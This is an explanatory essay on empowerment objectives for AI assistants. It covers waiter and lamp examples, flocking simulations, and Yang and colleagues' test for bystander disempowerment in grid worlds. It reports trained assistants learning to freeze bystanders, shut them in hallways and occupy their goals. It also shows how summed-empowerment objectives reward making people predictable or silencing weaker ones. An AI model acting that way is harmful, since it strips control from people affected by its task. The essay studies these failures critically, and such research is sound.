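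A user would sometimes want others suppressed. In the dungeon game, a companion that maximized the player's empowerment killed enemies that were about to shoot the player. A dead player has no empowerment, so the gain was large. But the calculation has no separate category for enemies, so a bystander who slightly obstructs the player also lowers the score, though by less.

### People who respond

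In the study-room example, the best Bob can do for Alice is to keep out of her way. But people also exercise much of their control through others. Suppose a diner orders one of eight dishes, and the outcome is the dish the waiter brings. The diner scores 3 bits if the waiter always brings what was ordered, and 0 if he always picks at random.

If he obeys half the time and otherwise picks at random from all eight dishes, the ordered dish arrives 9 times in 16 and each of the others 1 time in 16. The dish still has an entropy of 3 bits, but knowing the order leaves 2.22 bits of uncertainty, so the diner scores 0.78 bits.

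The diner's control depends on how the waiter responds to the order. A waiter who always brings soup is perfectly predictable, but the diner has 0 bits of empowerment. Removing the waiter also leaves the diner with 0 bits. An assistant trying to raise the diner's score therefore gains by making the waiter obedient.

The response doesn't even have to be correct. A waiter who always brings the dish listed after the one ordered still gives the diner 3 bits, because each order produces a different dish. Salge and Polani argue that a robot that reacts consistently to a person extends that person's influence, however its actions correspond to theirs, and that the person can learn to use the connection as a kind of gesture language. The calculation is the same when another person reacts instead of a robot.

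The diner's score rises fastest as the waiter approaches complete obedience. Going from never obeying to obeying one time in ten adds 0.04 bits, while going from nine times in ten to always adds 0.67 bits. The incentive to make the waiter obey is therefore strongest when he has only a little independence left. The score also falls by 0.19 bits if he reliably refuses to serve one dish and brings soup instead, even if that dish would have made the diner ill.

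Checking the waiter's own empowerment would not reveal the scripting. He could still bring any of the eight dishes, so his capacity is 3 bits even if he always obeys. Locking the kitchen would reduce it to 0. A rule that forbids an assistant to reduce anyone's capacity would therefore prevent suppression but allow scripting. The waiter's effective empowerment, by contrast, depends on what he actually does. If the scorer knows the order, it falls from 3 bits when he picks at random to 0 when he obeys.

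### A method for many agents

Exact tables become impractical with many agents and continuous movement. Shah and colleagues use an approximate method that treats the whole system as an interference channel, a communications model in which each sender has its own receiver but its signals leak into the others' receivers. Here, each agent's sequence of actions is a signal to its own later state, and everyone else's actions are interference.

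The method first simulates what would happen if nobody acted. It then measures how much each agent's later state would change in response to a small action by that agent or by any other. For agents that each control a single quantity, let gₙₘ be the sensitivity of agent n's outcome to agent m's action, pₘ the power of m's random actions, and σₙ² the variance of n's sensor noise. Agent n's effective noise is

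Nₙ = σₙ² + Σ_{m≠n} gₙₘ² pₘ,

and its score is

Eₙ = ½ log₂(1 + gₙₙ² pₙ / Nₙ).

This formula is for two people sharing a heater and weights each person's influence by sensitivity. The paper's full version uses matrices, so that agents can act in several ways at once, and natural logarithms instead of base-2 logarithms.

An agent that can act in several ways must divide a limited power budget among them. The best division, called water-filling, puts more power where there is less noise. Suppose Alice can adjust a room's temperature and brightness, with noise variances of 1 and 2, and has 3 units of power. She puts 2 units into temperature and 1 into brightness, so that noise plus power equals 3 in both, and scores 1.08 bits. If Bob puts 3 units of random power into temperature, the noise there rises to 4. Alice then does best by putting 0.5 units into temperature and 2.5 into brightness, and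 her score falls to 0.67 bits.

Bob's best allocation depends in turn on Alice's. In iterative water-filling, each agent repeatedly recalculates its allocation, treating the others' latest allocations as fixed, until the allocations settle. *Convergence of Iterative Water-Filling in Multi-User Non-Cooperative Power Control* (Wang, 2025) explains that if they do settle, the result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own allocation. Shah and colleagues rely on Wang's conditions for convergence to a single equilibrium.

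This equilibrium is used only for scoring. When the agents choose their real actions, a selfish ("egoistic") agent moves towards states where its own score is higher, and an altruistic agent towards states where a chosen other agent's score is higher. The scoring still assumes that every agent randomizes within its fixed power budget.

Behaving more predictably therefore does not in itself reduce an agent's noise. Real behaviour affects scores only by moving the system into states with different sensitivities. An altruist can help by finding a state where the other agent's actions have more effect or where less interference reaches that agent.

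### Two linked pendulums

Shah and colleagues first tested the method on two pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips. Each agent applied torque at its own hinge, and its score measured control over its own angle 1.3 seconds later. The researchers varied the maximum torque available to each agent.

When both agents were selfish and one was much stronger, the stronger one tended to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon held the weaker one back. When their strengths were similar, both could get upright together, and both then scored high, though generally lower than an agent that dominated a much weaker partner. With less than about 0.5 units of torque, neither agent got upright.

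In a second set of runs, the right-hand agent served the left-hand one. The left-hand agent got upright over a much wider range of strengths, including some at which it could not when both agents were selfish. It needed less torque when its helper was stronger.

The tendon transmits both the other agent's random torque, which is noise, and its pull, which limits movement even when predictable. Either could lower a score. Recomputing the scores in the same state with the other agent's power set to zero would separate the two effects.

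### A flock that splits in two

The larger experiment simulated 125 agents moving at constant speed in two dimensions, using the Vicsek model, a standard model of flocking in which each agent turns towards the average direction of its neighbours. Shah and colleagues gave the agents control over their turning and scored each one on its control over its own heading. Interference was almost entirely local. On average, an agent's heading was about 700 times more sensitive to another agent's actions in the closest pairs than in pairs in the next band of distance.

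Without the added control, the agents soon all moved in the same direction, and their average empowerment fell steadily. When each agent maximized its own empowerment, the average stayed substantially higher. The agents formed temporary strands and then a single band that wrapped around the space, with two streams moving in opposite directions. The usual measure of alignment, which is 1 when all agents share a heading, stayed near 0 because the streams' opposite headings cancelled out.

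So selfish agents did better on average than agents that followed their neighbours. The comparison does not show that selfishness is best for the group, since the baseline agents were not trying to raise anyone's score.

A similar goal can produce the opposite pattern. Charlesworth and Turner (2019), in *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, simulated discs that moved to keep as many different future views available as possible. Each disc had 40 visual sensors, which detected whether other discs filled most of a segment of its view. The disc looked four steps ahead, assuming the others would continue in a straight line, and chose the move that led to the most distinct views. Groups of 50 stayed together, with near-perfect alignment of about 0.98.

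The other discs provided variety, since a disc with no others in view would see the same empty scene wherever it went. The straight-line assumption meant that the others added no noise, and the alignment made that assumption nearly correct. Shah and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own flock to the choice of sensor, but the model of other agents and the rules of motion also differ, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

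Charlesworth and Turner also replaced the straight-line assumption with models in which the other discs kept to a given degree of alignment. They measured the resulting alignment, fed it back into the model and repeated this until the assumed and measured values agreed. This is one way to make a score based on predicted behaviour consistent with the behaviour it produces. In one of these models, the flock broke up if the assumed alignment was below about 0.9.

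### A flock that serves one agent

In another experiment, Shah and colleagues designated one of 100 agents as the "leader". The leader maximized its own score, and the other 99 also acted to raise that score, which rose. The 99 aligned with each other, and the leader moved in the opposite direction. Shah and colleagues write that the collective "sacrifices its own directional freedom" so that the leader can differ from the group.

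Of these experiments, this one most resembles an assistant that serves one user in a crowd, but the other agents do not follow the "leader". The leader's score counts only control over its own heading, so the others would not raise it by following. If the outcome also included the others' headings, they could raise the leader's score by copying its turns, as the obedient waiter raises the diner's.

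The rules of motion suggest why opposition works. An agent's neighbours pull its heading towards theirs. If it already points the same way, they pull it back whenever it turns, so its steering has little lasting effect. If it points directly against them, its heading is unstable, like an upright pendulum. A slight turn to either side grows as the neighbours pull it further round, so a small action can greatly change its later heading. The pull is strongest when all the neighbours point the same way. This would explain why the leader heads against the others and why the others align with each other.

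The scoring method does not directly reward the leader for the 99 agents becoming predictable. It assumes that each of them randomizes within its power budget, even if they are actually moving in perfect formation. Their alignment can affect the leader's score only through the sensitivities. It may amplify the leader's own steering, as at the tipping point, and it may also damp the interference, because aligned neighbours would pull each other back into line after any random turn.

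The experiment therefore shows that raising one agent's score can take away other agents' freedom to choose their direction, but it does not show that the score rewarded predictability itself. A test of scripting would need a score based on predicted behaviour, in which an agent adds less noise as its actual steering becomes more regular. Such a score would create an incentive to make others predictable, in addition to the existing incentive to restrict their steering.

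It is also uncertain how much empowerment the other 99 agents lost, because the paper describes their sacrifice without quantifying it. They probably lost some, since average empowerment fell as the flock aligned in the 125-agent baseline. The 99 were willing helpers, and each chose its actions separately. A single assistant controlling all 99 could coordinate them and might find a different arrangement. The result shows what this objective favours when the agents who lose out don't resist.

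### How far control is zero-sum

Salge and Polani describe control over a shared variable as a limited resource, so that if one agent has full control, the other has none. They illustrate this with a simulated robot that shuts down when a person comes too close. When the robot is within a certain ring around the person, the person can determine whether it moves by stepping forwards or back. In that ring, the person has high influence over the robot's position, and the robot's control over its own position begins to fall.

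The claim holds for control that people actually exercise over one variable, but not for empowerment scores in general. Suppose two people each have a switch for the same lamp and never touch it. Under the predicted-behaviour model, each scores 1 bit because each could control the lamp as long as the other does nothing, even though they could not both use that control at once.

The pendulum results are mixed on whether empowerment is zero-sum. The highest individual scores came from dominating a weaker partner, which fits a zero-sum reading. But agents of similar strength could both do well, and an altruistic partner could lift the other to a position it could not reach when both were selfish. The 125-agent flock is clearer evidence against a fixed total, since average empowerment depended on how the agents arranged themselves.

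The distance between agents can also change their total. For their corridor example, Capdepuy and colleagues also computed how much information the two agents could convey together through their final positions if they acted independently and could stand still as well as move. The total was 2.5 bits when they started side by side, 2.92 bits with one empty tile between them, and 3.17 bits with two. With two empty tiles, neither agent could get in the other's way, and each had its full 1.58 bits. An assistant that moved the agents apart to help one would therefore also help the other.

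## Testing whether an assistant disempowers bystanders

An assistant that helps one person may lower other people's control, raise it or leave it unchanged, and we can't tell which from the user's score. Yang and colleagues developed a test for this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They train an assistant for a user, let it act in a world that also contains a bystander, and measure the bystander's effective empowerment. They then repeat the measurement with a reference assistant in the same world with the same two people. If the bystander's effective empowerment is higher with the reference assistant, the trained assistant has disempowered them.

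*Who's in Charge?*, an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, uses "disempowerment" differently, to mean interactions that risk distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. It found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. That rate is not comparable with the rates in Yang and colleagues' test, which concern a bystander's control over a simulated world.

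### The definition

Let Alice be the user and Bob the bystander. Bob's effective empowerment in state s over a horizon of H steps is

E_B(s; π) = I(A₀, …, A_{H−1}; S_H | S₀ = s),

where the A's are Bob's actions and π is the assistant's policy. Alice and Bob follow fixed policies of their own. The assistant can affect the score by responding to Bob's actions and so changing what they lead to. Over time, it also affects which states Bob gets into. Yang and colleagues therefore add up his scores over a whole episode:

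J_B(π) = expected value of Σ_t γ^t E_B(S_t; π).

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. Bystander disempowerment is the difference between the two totals:

D_B = J_B(π_ref) − J_B(π).

Suppose an episode has three steps and γ is 0.9. When the reference assistant is present, Bob scores 2 bits at every step, and his discounted total is 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.42. When the trained assistant is present, he scores 2 bits and then 1 bit twice, and his total is 2 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 3.71. D_B is the difference, 1.71. Because D_B is a discounted total over time, it grows with the length of the episode and doesn't measure how many bits Bob lacks at any one moment.

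The calculation doesn't require knowing Bob's goals, and it differs from older measures of an AI system's side effects. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) penalizes an agent for making states of the world harder for that agent to reach. Yang and colleagues object that a state can stay reachable even if a bystander's actions no longer affect whether it is reached. If an assistant drives Bob around town on its own schedule, he may still visit every street, but his choices don't affect where he goes.

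### The theorem on trade-off actions

Yang and colleagues also give a condition for disempowerment, based on actions that help Alice at Bob's expense. Let V_B(s; π) be the discounted total of empowerment that Bob can expect from state s onwards beside assistant π. Let Q_B(s, a; π) be the same total if the assistant's next action is a. The loss to Bob from action a is

ℓ_B(s, a) = V_B(s; π_ref) − Q_B(s, a; π),

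and the gain to Alice is

g_U(s, a) = Q_U(s, a; π) − V_U(s; π_ref).

A trade-off action gains Alice at least δ_U and costs Bob at least δ_B, with both thresholds above zero. The quantity η measures how much more often the trained assistant picks such actions than the reference assistant would in the same states:

η = Σ_s d(s) · max(0, π(T | s) − π_ref(T | s)).

Here d(s) is the discounted number of times the trained assistant's episodes pass through s, and π(T | s) is the probability that it picks a trade-off action there. Finally, ε is an upper limit on what Bob gains outside the trade-off actions. The theorem is that D_B is positive whenever

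η δ_B > ε.

For example, if the trained assistant makes four extra trade-off choices that each take at least half a unit from Bob, and he gains at most one unit elsewhere, he loses overall.

The theorem assumes very little about the world or the training method. The argument does not even use Alice's gain, since actions that harmed Bob without helping anyone would lead to the same conclusion. But the theorem does not predict which worlds or objectives lead an assistant to choose trade-off actions. Checking its condition requires the long-run values of both policies, which are already enough to compute D_B directly.

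Adding up the losses can also count the same harm more than once, because ℓ_B already includes everything that happens later. Suppose an assistant has ten successive chances to open a gate, and opening it once would add 1 unit to Bob's total. The reference assistant opens the gate at the first chance, while the trained one never does, which helps Alice. Ignoring discounting, Bob loses 1 unit, but each of the ten refusals counts as a loss of 1 relative to the reference, so η δ_B is 10. If the trained assistant had given Bob a separate benefit of 2 units before reaching the gate, he would be better off overall, yet the condition would still classify him as disempowered. The theorem is therefore reliable only if the losses don't overlap or ε is large enough to cover the overlap.

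A standard result in reinforcement learning, the performance difference lemma, avoids this double counting. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) restates it and credits Kakade and Langford. The lemma values each action as if the reference policy took over immediately afterwards:

L(s, a) = V_B(s; π_ref) − Q_B(s, a; π_ref).

In the gate example, the first nine refusals cost nothing, because the reference assistant would open the gate at the next chance. Only the tenth costs 1 unit. The lemma assumes that a state's score is the same under both policies. Effective empowerment can depend on the policy, so the exact formula needs one more term:

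D_B = Σ_s d(s) [E_B(s; π_ref) − E_B(s; π) + Σ_a π(a | s) L(s, a)].

The difference between the two E_B terms is what Bob loses because the trained assistant responds differently to his actions. The sum over L is what he loses because the assistant takes him to worse states. With this formula, unlike with the theorem's condition, a developer can see which actions caused the loss.

### Disempower-Grid

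Yang and colleagues ran the test in Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated grid worlds with walls and boxes, each shared by a user, a bystander and an assistant. The two people cannot move boxes or pass through them. An embodied assistant occupies a cell and can move only boxes next to it, while a non-embodied one can move any box to a neighbouring open cell. Each person earns a reward of 1 for reaching their goal, which then reappears elsewhere. The two people's rewards are independent, so one can reach goals without reducing the other's reward.

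According to an earlier version of *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first trained the user and the bystander together to reach their goals beside an assistant that acted at random. They then fixed both people's policies and trained the assistant, which could see neither person's goal. Training all three on one layout with one objective took 55 seconds on a single graphics card, so repeating the test on many layouts takes little computing time.

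In the revised paper's main experiment, Yang and colleagues compared assistants that maximized the user's empowerment with assistants that inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. They generated 100 layouts on 5-by-5 grids for each of four conditions, which differed in what the assistant could do. The horizon was three steps, and the reference assistant acted at random.

Between 27% and 96% of layouts showed disempowerment, depending on the condition and the objective. Both extremes occurred when the assistant could freeze the bystander, with 96% under goal inference and 27% under empowerment maximization. With 100 layouts, the standard error is about 2 percentage points for the 96% rate and 4 for the 27% rate, so chance in the choice of layouts cannot explain the gap. Since the layouts did not depend on the objective, the gap also shows that disempowerment is not simply a property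 of the layout. Giving the assistant more powers did not always increase disempowerment, since the lowest rate occurred when it had the extra power to freeze the bystander.

A rate like this depends on the threshold for counting a layout. The definition counts any positive D_B, however small. If a scorer applied it to noisy estimates without a significance test, an assistant with no effect on the bystander would appear to disempower him in about half the layouts, so a rate of 27% would not be evidence of harm. The average size of the loss is more informative than the rate, because one large loss can matter more than many tiny ones.

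### How the bystanders lost control

Yang and colleagues identify four mechanisms: occupying a goal, narrowing a passage, leaving someone trapped, and freezing.

An assistant or a box that occupies Bob's goal cell can stop his rewards altogether, because a new goal appears only when he reaches the old one. But empowerment counts the goal cell the same as any other. If Bob could reliably reach any of 25 cells, losing one would reduce his empowerment by log₂(25/24), or about 0.06 bits. A test that reports only empowerment can therefore make a serious obstruction look minor, so it helps to record the bystander's rewards as well.

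The November version gives a clear example of a blocked passage. Alice starts in a corner, and the assistant frees her by pushing a box to the right, which shuts Bob in a hallway. The assistant could pull the box back later, but it never does. Yang and colleagues note that the assistant would have helped Alice just as much by stepping aside instead. Pushing the box still qualifies as a trade-off action because the theorem compares it with the reference assistant's behaviour, not with the best alternative. In this case the objective rewarded both ways of helping Alice equally, and training settled on the one that harmed Bob.

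A bystander can also end up trapped because the assistant never opens a way out. A random assistant would sometimes move the right box by accident, so by comparison the trained assistant counts as disempowering him, even though it has done nothing to him. Whether this is a harm or only a failure to help depends on what people expect of the assistant, and D_B does not distinguish the two cases.

Removing some of the assistant's powers did not reliably protect the bystander. In the November experiments, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less than one that could do both, but disempowered the bystander to a similar degree. An assistant that can only push also cannot undo some of its mistakes.

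Unlike the other three mechanisms, freezing acts on the person directly. In the November version, the assistant could stop the bystander from moving for four steps at a time.

### What the estimator measures

The experiments estimate these scores by simulation, and the estimator differs from the formal definition in several ways. Starting from the current state, the program chooses a first action for the person it is scoring, simulates three steps while everyone else moves at random, and records the cell where that person ends up. After many repetitions, it estimates the mutual information between the first action and the final cell.

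| | Formal definition | Estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's actions | The whole sequence | The first action only |
| Outcome | The state of the whole world | Bob's own position |
| Alice's behaviour | Her actual policy | Random moves |
| The assistant's behaviour | The policy under test | Random moves |

The scores depend greatly on which actions are measured. Suppose Bob is on an endless empty grid and, at each of three steps, is equally likely to move in any of four directions or stay put. His full sequence of actions shares 4.25 bits of information with his final position. His first action alone shares only 0.71 bits, because the two random actions that follow obscure its effect. Scores from the estimator therefore can't be compared with those from a program that counts whole sequences.

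*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* provides a precedent for counting one action, defining effective empowerment as the information that a person's current action carries about a state at a random later time. It computes that information under the actual behaviour of both the person and the assistant, whereas Yang and colleagues' estimator replaces everyone else's behaviour with random moves.

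The formal definition, taken literally, would often be useless for a goal-directed bystander. If Bob always takes the shortest path to his goal, his effective empowerment is already close to 0, so locking him in a cupboard would barely change it. The formula in the November version avoids this problem by treating the scored person's actions as uniformly random. It measures what Bob's first move could change, even if he would have made only one of the possible moves.

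Making the assistant random is harder to justify in a test of that assistant. Suppose the trained assistant watches a doorway and steps into it whenever Bob approaches. Under the formal definition, Bob's score falls because several of his actions now have the same result. In the estimator's simulations, the assistant moves randomly, so the doorway is often clear and Bob keeps much of his score. Yang and colleagues introduce disempowerment with this situation, where a bystander's different actions lead to the same future state because of the assistant's policy.

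Since the simulated assistant is always random, the estimator gives each state the same score whichever assistant is under test. The two E_B terms in the exact formula for D_B therefore cancel, and only the losses from reaching worse states remain. The trained assistant can lower Bob's measured score only by changing the state the simulation starts from, for example by leaving a box beside him.

The short horizon can also hide losses. A blocked doorway four cells away cannot affect a three-step score until Bob moves closer, and if the assistant keeps him from moving closer, the test may never record the loss.

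### Why freezing was rarer in one objective's results

Yang and colleagues suggest that the gap between 96% and 27% arises because the empowerment estimator assumes random moves, which leaves less to gain from freezing the bystander. For an assistant that infers the user's goal, the bystander's movements are noise, and freezing him removes it.

The explanation is a hypothesis that no experiment in the paper isolates. It requires that freezing Bob remove noise from Alice's score, which doesn't happen if the estimator's simulations let him move again as soon as they begin. In that case, a freeze doesn't directly reduce Bob's own simulated score either, and the test could detect it only indirectly, for example because he remains stuck in a corner where he has few moves. Some freezing would go uncounted, and the 27% rate could be too low.

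If Bob instead stays frozen in the simulation, a four-step freeze outlasts the three-step horizon, so his score is 0 immediately after the freeze and the test detects it. But he becomes a fixed, predictable obstacle in the simulation of Alice's future. Freezing him can then raise her score when he is close enough to get in her way, and the proposed explanation no longer works.

The November 2025 results also fit the hypothesis poorly. In a hand-built layout that allowed freezing, an assistant that maximized the user's empowerment learned to freeze the bystander, and did so more often as training went on. The user's empowerment and the bystander's losses increased along with the freezing. So random moves in the estimator at most weaken the incentive to freeze.

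The difference in freezing could also come from the objectives' different time horizons, even if neither treated Bob's movements as noise. An assistant that is helping Alice reach a goal across the grid benefits if Bob stays out of her way for the whole journey, while one that maximizes her three-step empowerment benefits from keeping him away only when he could interfere within three steps.

Two further experiments would help to decide between the explanations. In the first, a researcher would replace the random bystander in the estimator with Bob's actual policy and keep the horizon at three steps. More freezing of Bob would support Yang and colleagues' hypothesis. In the second, the researcher would keep the random bystander and lengthen the horizon. More freezing in that case would support the horizon explanation. Both experiments should count freezes directly, because the disempowerment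 rate also includes blocked passages and occupied goals.

Until someone runs such experiments, the 27% figure is poor evidence that maximizing empowerment is safe for bystanders. A developer might improve the estimator by having it predict other people's real behaviour, which would restore the incentive to freeze them.

### How the claims changed between versions

Yang and colleagues' conclusions became more cautious over successive versions. In the earliest, a Cognitive Science Society conference abstract titled *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) report developing and testing extensions of empowerment that let an assistant empower one person without harming another. By November, they had found that adding the bystander's score to the objective reduced the harm but also lowered the user's reward. The revised paper studies assistants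 that serve the user alone and leaves combined objectives outside its scope.

The evidence on how often disempowerment happens also changed. In November, Yang and colleagues used hand-built layouts and 110 variations of one of them, with the goals and a key in different positions. The empowerment-maximizing assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of the 110 variations, or 96%, which is unrelated to the later 96% figure for goal inference with freezing. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and the assistant could not push the box there. All 110 variations had the same walls, boxes and starting positions, including the hallway that made blocking possible, so they amount to one layout tested many times. The 100 generated layouts per condition in the revised paper are much better evidence.

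The criterion also differed. In November, a layout counted if the user's empowerment rose and the bystander's fell between the first five and the last five rounds of training. The later definition compares the trained assistant with a reference assistant and doesn't require the user to gain anything. An assistant that only got in everybody's way would count under the later definition but not the earlier one.

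### The choice of reference

The size and sign of D_B depend on the reference assistant. Suppose Bob's total score is 20 with an idle assistant, 22 with the trained assistant, and 24 with a random assistant that sometimes clears his path by accident. The trained assistant has disempowered Bob by 2 relative to the random one and empowered him by 2 relative to the idle one.

An idle reference is right for judging whether Bob would be better off if nobody had switched the assistant on. A random reference shows whether training made the assistant worse for Bob than one that uses the same powers at random. This comparison suits an experiment on training objectives, but few people would be choosing between a trained assistant and a random one for their home. If an assistant is already in use, its current version may be the most useful reference for judging an update.

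Krakovna and colleagues found that a poor comparison can cause harm when it becomes part of the training objective. In one of their test worlds, a restaurant conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. An agent penalized for departing from the starting state takes the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would be irreversible. Comparing with a world in which the agent had done nothing avoids this, but causes a different problem in another test world. The agent there earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt, then puts the vase back so that it breaks, as it would have without the agent.

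The remedy is to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, after the same history, and to simulate the delayed effects. The performance difference lemma makes a similar step-by-step comparison with the reference policy. Comparing step by step is a better starting point than a single total for using disempowerment as a penalty and not only as a test.

### From small grids to real assistants

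The simulated people in Disempower-Grid follow fixed policies, so the test misses how real people would adapt to the assistant. A real Bob might reduce his losses by finding another route, complaining, or switching the assistant off. He might also come to believe that trying is pointless and stop going to places he could still reach. Disempower-Grid also has only one bystander, so it can't measure small losses spread over many people.

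On a 5-by-5 grid, a few boxes can close off much of the space. In November, Yang and colleagues wrote that disempowerment in their grids required a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person can pass through at a time. The disempowerment rates therefore depend heavily on how the researchers generated the layouts, and are not estimates of how often an assistant would disempower people in a home or hospital.

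Assistants based on language models can harm people other than their users. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes tests in a simulated shop where an agent looked up a customer's record and a second customer also matched. When the system returned the wrong customer first, agents changed that person's account and leaked their data. Showing the agents every match reduced both errors. The study did not measure empowerment, and the agents made these errors because they lacked information, not because their objective rewarded control. Showing every match would not stop an assistant that knowingly blocks a bystander.

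### A checklist for running the test

1. Choose the reference assistant according to the decision at stake, and report results for an idle reference as well.
2. State the horizon, the actions and the outcome that the score counts, and make the horizon long enough to reach the exits that people need.
3. Let the scored person's first actions vary, but simulate the assistant with the policy under test.
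4. Check how the simulation treats locks, freezes and other interventions that are in force when it starts.
5. Compute the scores with other people's actual policies and with random moves, and report any layout where the sign of D_B changes.
6. Compare the reference assistant with itself, using different random seeds, to find how often noise alone produces a positive D_B.
7. Report the size of the losses, the bystander's success in reaching goals and the number of direct interventions, along with the percentage of layouts.
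8. Look for an action that would have helped the user as much without the loss to the bystander.
9. Retrain the simulated people beside the finished assistant, and measure again.

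## Adding up individual scores

An obvious fix for an objective that ignores Bob is to have the assistant maximize summed empowerment, the total of Alice's and Bob's separately computed scores. The assistant then no longer has a reason to block Bob when stepping aside would help Alice just as much. But it will still block him whenever Alice gains more than he loses. And if the two share an outcome, the total can be highest when one or both of them have stopped making choices.

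### Totals for the lamp

Suppose Alice and Bob flip their staircase switches at the same moment, with probabilities p and q. Under the predicted-behaviour model, Alice's capacity is 1 − h(q) and Bob's is 1 − h(p), so the total is

2 − h(p) − h(q).

The total is 0 if both people flip half the time and 2 bits if neither ever flips. An assistant that maximizes the total will therefore try to make both people predictable. Each could then control the lamp, as long as the other never touches it.

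Effective empowerment gives a different total. If r = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) is the probability that the lamp ends up lit, the two scores add up to

2h(r) − h(p) − h(q).

This total peaks at 1 bit, when either person flips half the time and the other is completely predictable. If both have to flip equally often, the highest total is 0.43 bits, when each flips about one time in eight.

The table gives the total in bits for four kinds of score.

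| Scores added | Both flip at random | Only Alice flips, at random | Neither flips | Bob's switch is locked, Alice flips at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity, predicted behaviour | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Effective empowerment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Capacity, fixed randomness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional capacity | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If both people start out flipping their switches at random, locking Bob's switch adds 1 bit to three of the totals and subtracts 1 bit from the fourth. The choice of model therefore matters more here than the decision to add the scores.

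Using the conditional total protects Bob's switch, but it overstates what the two can do because it is calculated as if each knew the other's simultaneous move. The total also stays at 2 bits whatever their habits are, so scripting does not change it.

### A budget for independent choices

The 1-bit ceiling on effective empowerment is an instance of a general rule. Suppose n people act independently, with actions A₁ to Aₙ, and share one outcome S. The chain rule for mutual information splits their joint influence into one term per person:

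I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S) = Σᵢ I(Aᵢ; S | A₁, …, Aᵢ₋₁).

Because the actions are independent, the earlier ones reveal nothing about Aᵢ on their own. Each term therefore equals the information that the outcome and the earlier actions together give about Aᵢ, which is at least as much as the outcome gives alone:

I(Aᵢ; S | A₁, …, Aᵢ₋₁) = I(Aᵢ; S, A₁, …, Aᵢ₋₁) ≥ I(Aᵢ; S).

Adding up the terms gives the budget:

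Σᵢ I(Aᵢ; S) ≤ I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S) ≤ H(S) ≤ log₂(number of outcomes).

The effective empowerment of people who share a lamp adds up to at most 1 bit, however many people there are. If they share a heater with four settings, the limit is 2 bits. Once the total reaches the limit, one person can gain empowerment only if someone else loses some.

The sum of the individual scores can also be less than the joint information. *Quantifying synergistic information using intermediate stochastic variables* (2016) calls the difference "whole minus sum", which is one way to measure the influence people have only in combination. When Alice and Bob each decide at random whether to flip the lamp, the difference is the full 1 bit. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) uses the same XOR structure to show that two inputs can jointly determine an outcome that carries almost no information about either input alone.

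Other shared outcomes lie in between. Suppose a door opens only if Alice and Bob both press their buttons, and each presses half the time. This is the AND gate that *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) analyses. Each person has 0.311 bits, and another 0.189 bits appear only when their choices are considered together. If Bob always pressed his button, Alice would have 1 bit, so the sum of their individual scores would rise from 0.62 to 1. If he never pressed it, neither would have any control. The assistant therefore gains by making Bob predictable only if it gets him to press the button reliably.

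The proof requires independent choices. Suppose Bob presses his button exactly when Alice presses hers, and she presses half the time. The state of the door then reveals both actions, so each person scores 1 bit. The total is 2 bits for an outcome that can hold only 1, because the same bit counts twice. An assistant trained on scores from observed behaviour could therefore exceed the limit by getting people to copy one another. A scorer can prevent this by simulating each person's choices independently.

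### Why capacities can exceed the budget

The capacities in a sum can require incompatible habits. Alice gets a full bit only if she flips at random and Bob is predictable, and Bob gets one only if the reverse is true. No pair of habits gives both a full bit, so their capacities can total 2 bits even though their effective empowerments never total more than 1.

*A near-optimal direct-sum theorem for communication complexity* (2020) proves a related inequality. The capacity of the joint channel, from everybody's actions together to the outcome, is at least as large as the smallest total of individual capacities over all independent ways of acting. For the lamp, the joint capacity is 1 bit and the smallest total is 0. Some independent ways of acting therefore keep the total within the joint capacity, but an assistant looking for the largest total will choose others.

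A scorer can make the budget hold again by calculating everyone's score from one consistent set of habits. In the equilibrium that Shah and colleagues compute, capacity and effective empowerment are equal, so the budget applies to any outcome the agents share. For the lamp, at least one person flips half the time in every such equilibrium, and the total lies between 0 and 1.

Information theorists study the same conflict as a multiple-access channel, in which several senders share one receiver. Instead of giving a single total, they describe which combinations of rates the senders can achieve. For the lamp, each person can have up to 1 bit if the other cooperates, but their combined total can't exceed 1 bit. They could split that bit equally by taking turns. *Network information theory for classical-quantum channels* (2012) calls this trade-off between the senders' rates the key aspect of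 the problem.

### Many people at one heater

With a power of 15, one person alone at the heater scores 2 bits, but Alice and Bob together score only 0.48 bits each, for a total of 0.95. Locking Bob's dial would therefore more than double the total. With n active people, it is

(n/2) log₂(1 + 15/(1 + 15(n − 1))).

This gives a total of 0.85 bits for three people and 0.75 for ten, and the total approaches 1/(2 ln 2), or 0.72 bits, as the number of people grows. So a crowd in which everyone can turn the dial has a lower total than one person alone.

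An assistant that could turn the dials' power down gradually would still get the largest heater total by leaving each dial at full power or switching it off. *Optimality of binary power-control in a single cell via majorization* (Inaltekin and Hanly, 2011) proves the same result for the sum of the rates of mobile phones sending signals to one base station. That sum has the same form as the heater total, because the station treats every other phone's signal as noise when it reads one phone's signal.

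To see why, fix the total power B that reaches the receiver and let N be the background noise. A person who contributes power x scores

½ log₂((N + B)/(N + B − x)).

This curve gets steeper as x grows, so the total rises when power moves from a weaker person to a stronger one.

The phones that stay on are those with the strongest signals. Suppose Alice's power is 1.5 and Bob's is 1, with a noise variance of 1. When both are active, Alice scores 0.40 bits and Bob scores 0.24. If the assistant silences Bob, Alice scores 0.66. She gains slightly more than he loses, so the assistant silences him. With two people of equal strength, the assistant leaves both active only if each person's power is below 1.618 times the noise variance. If the strongest person's power is at least e − 1, or about 1.72, times the noise variance, the assistant silences everyone else, however many there are.

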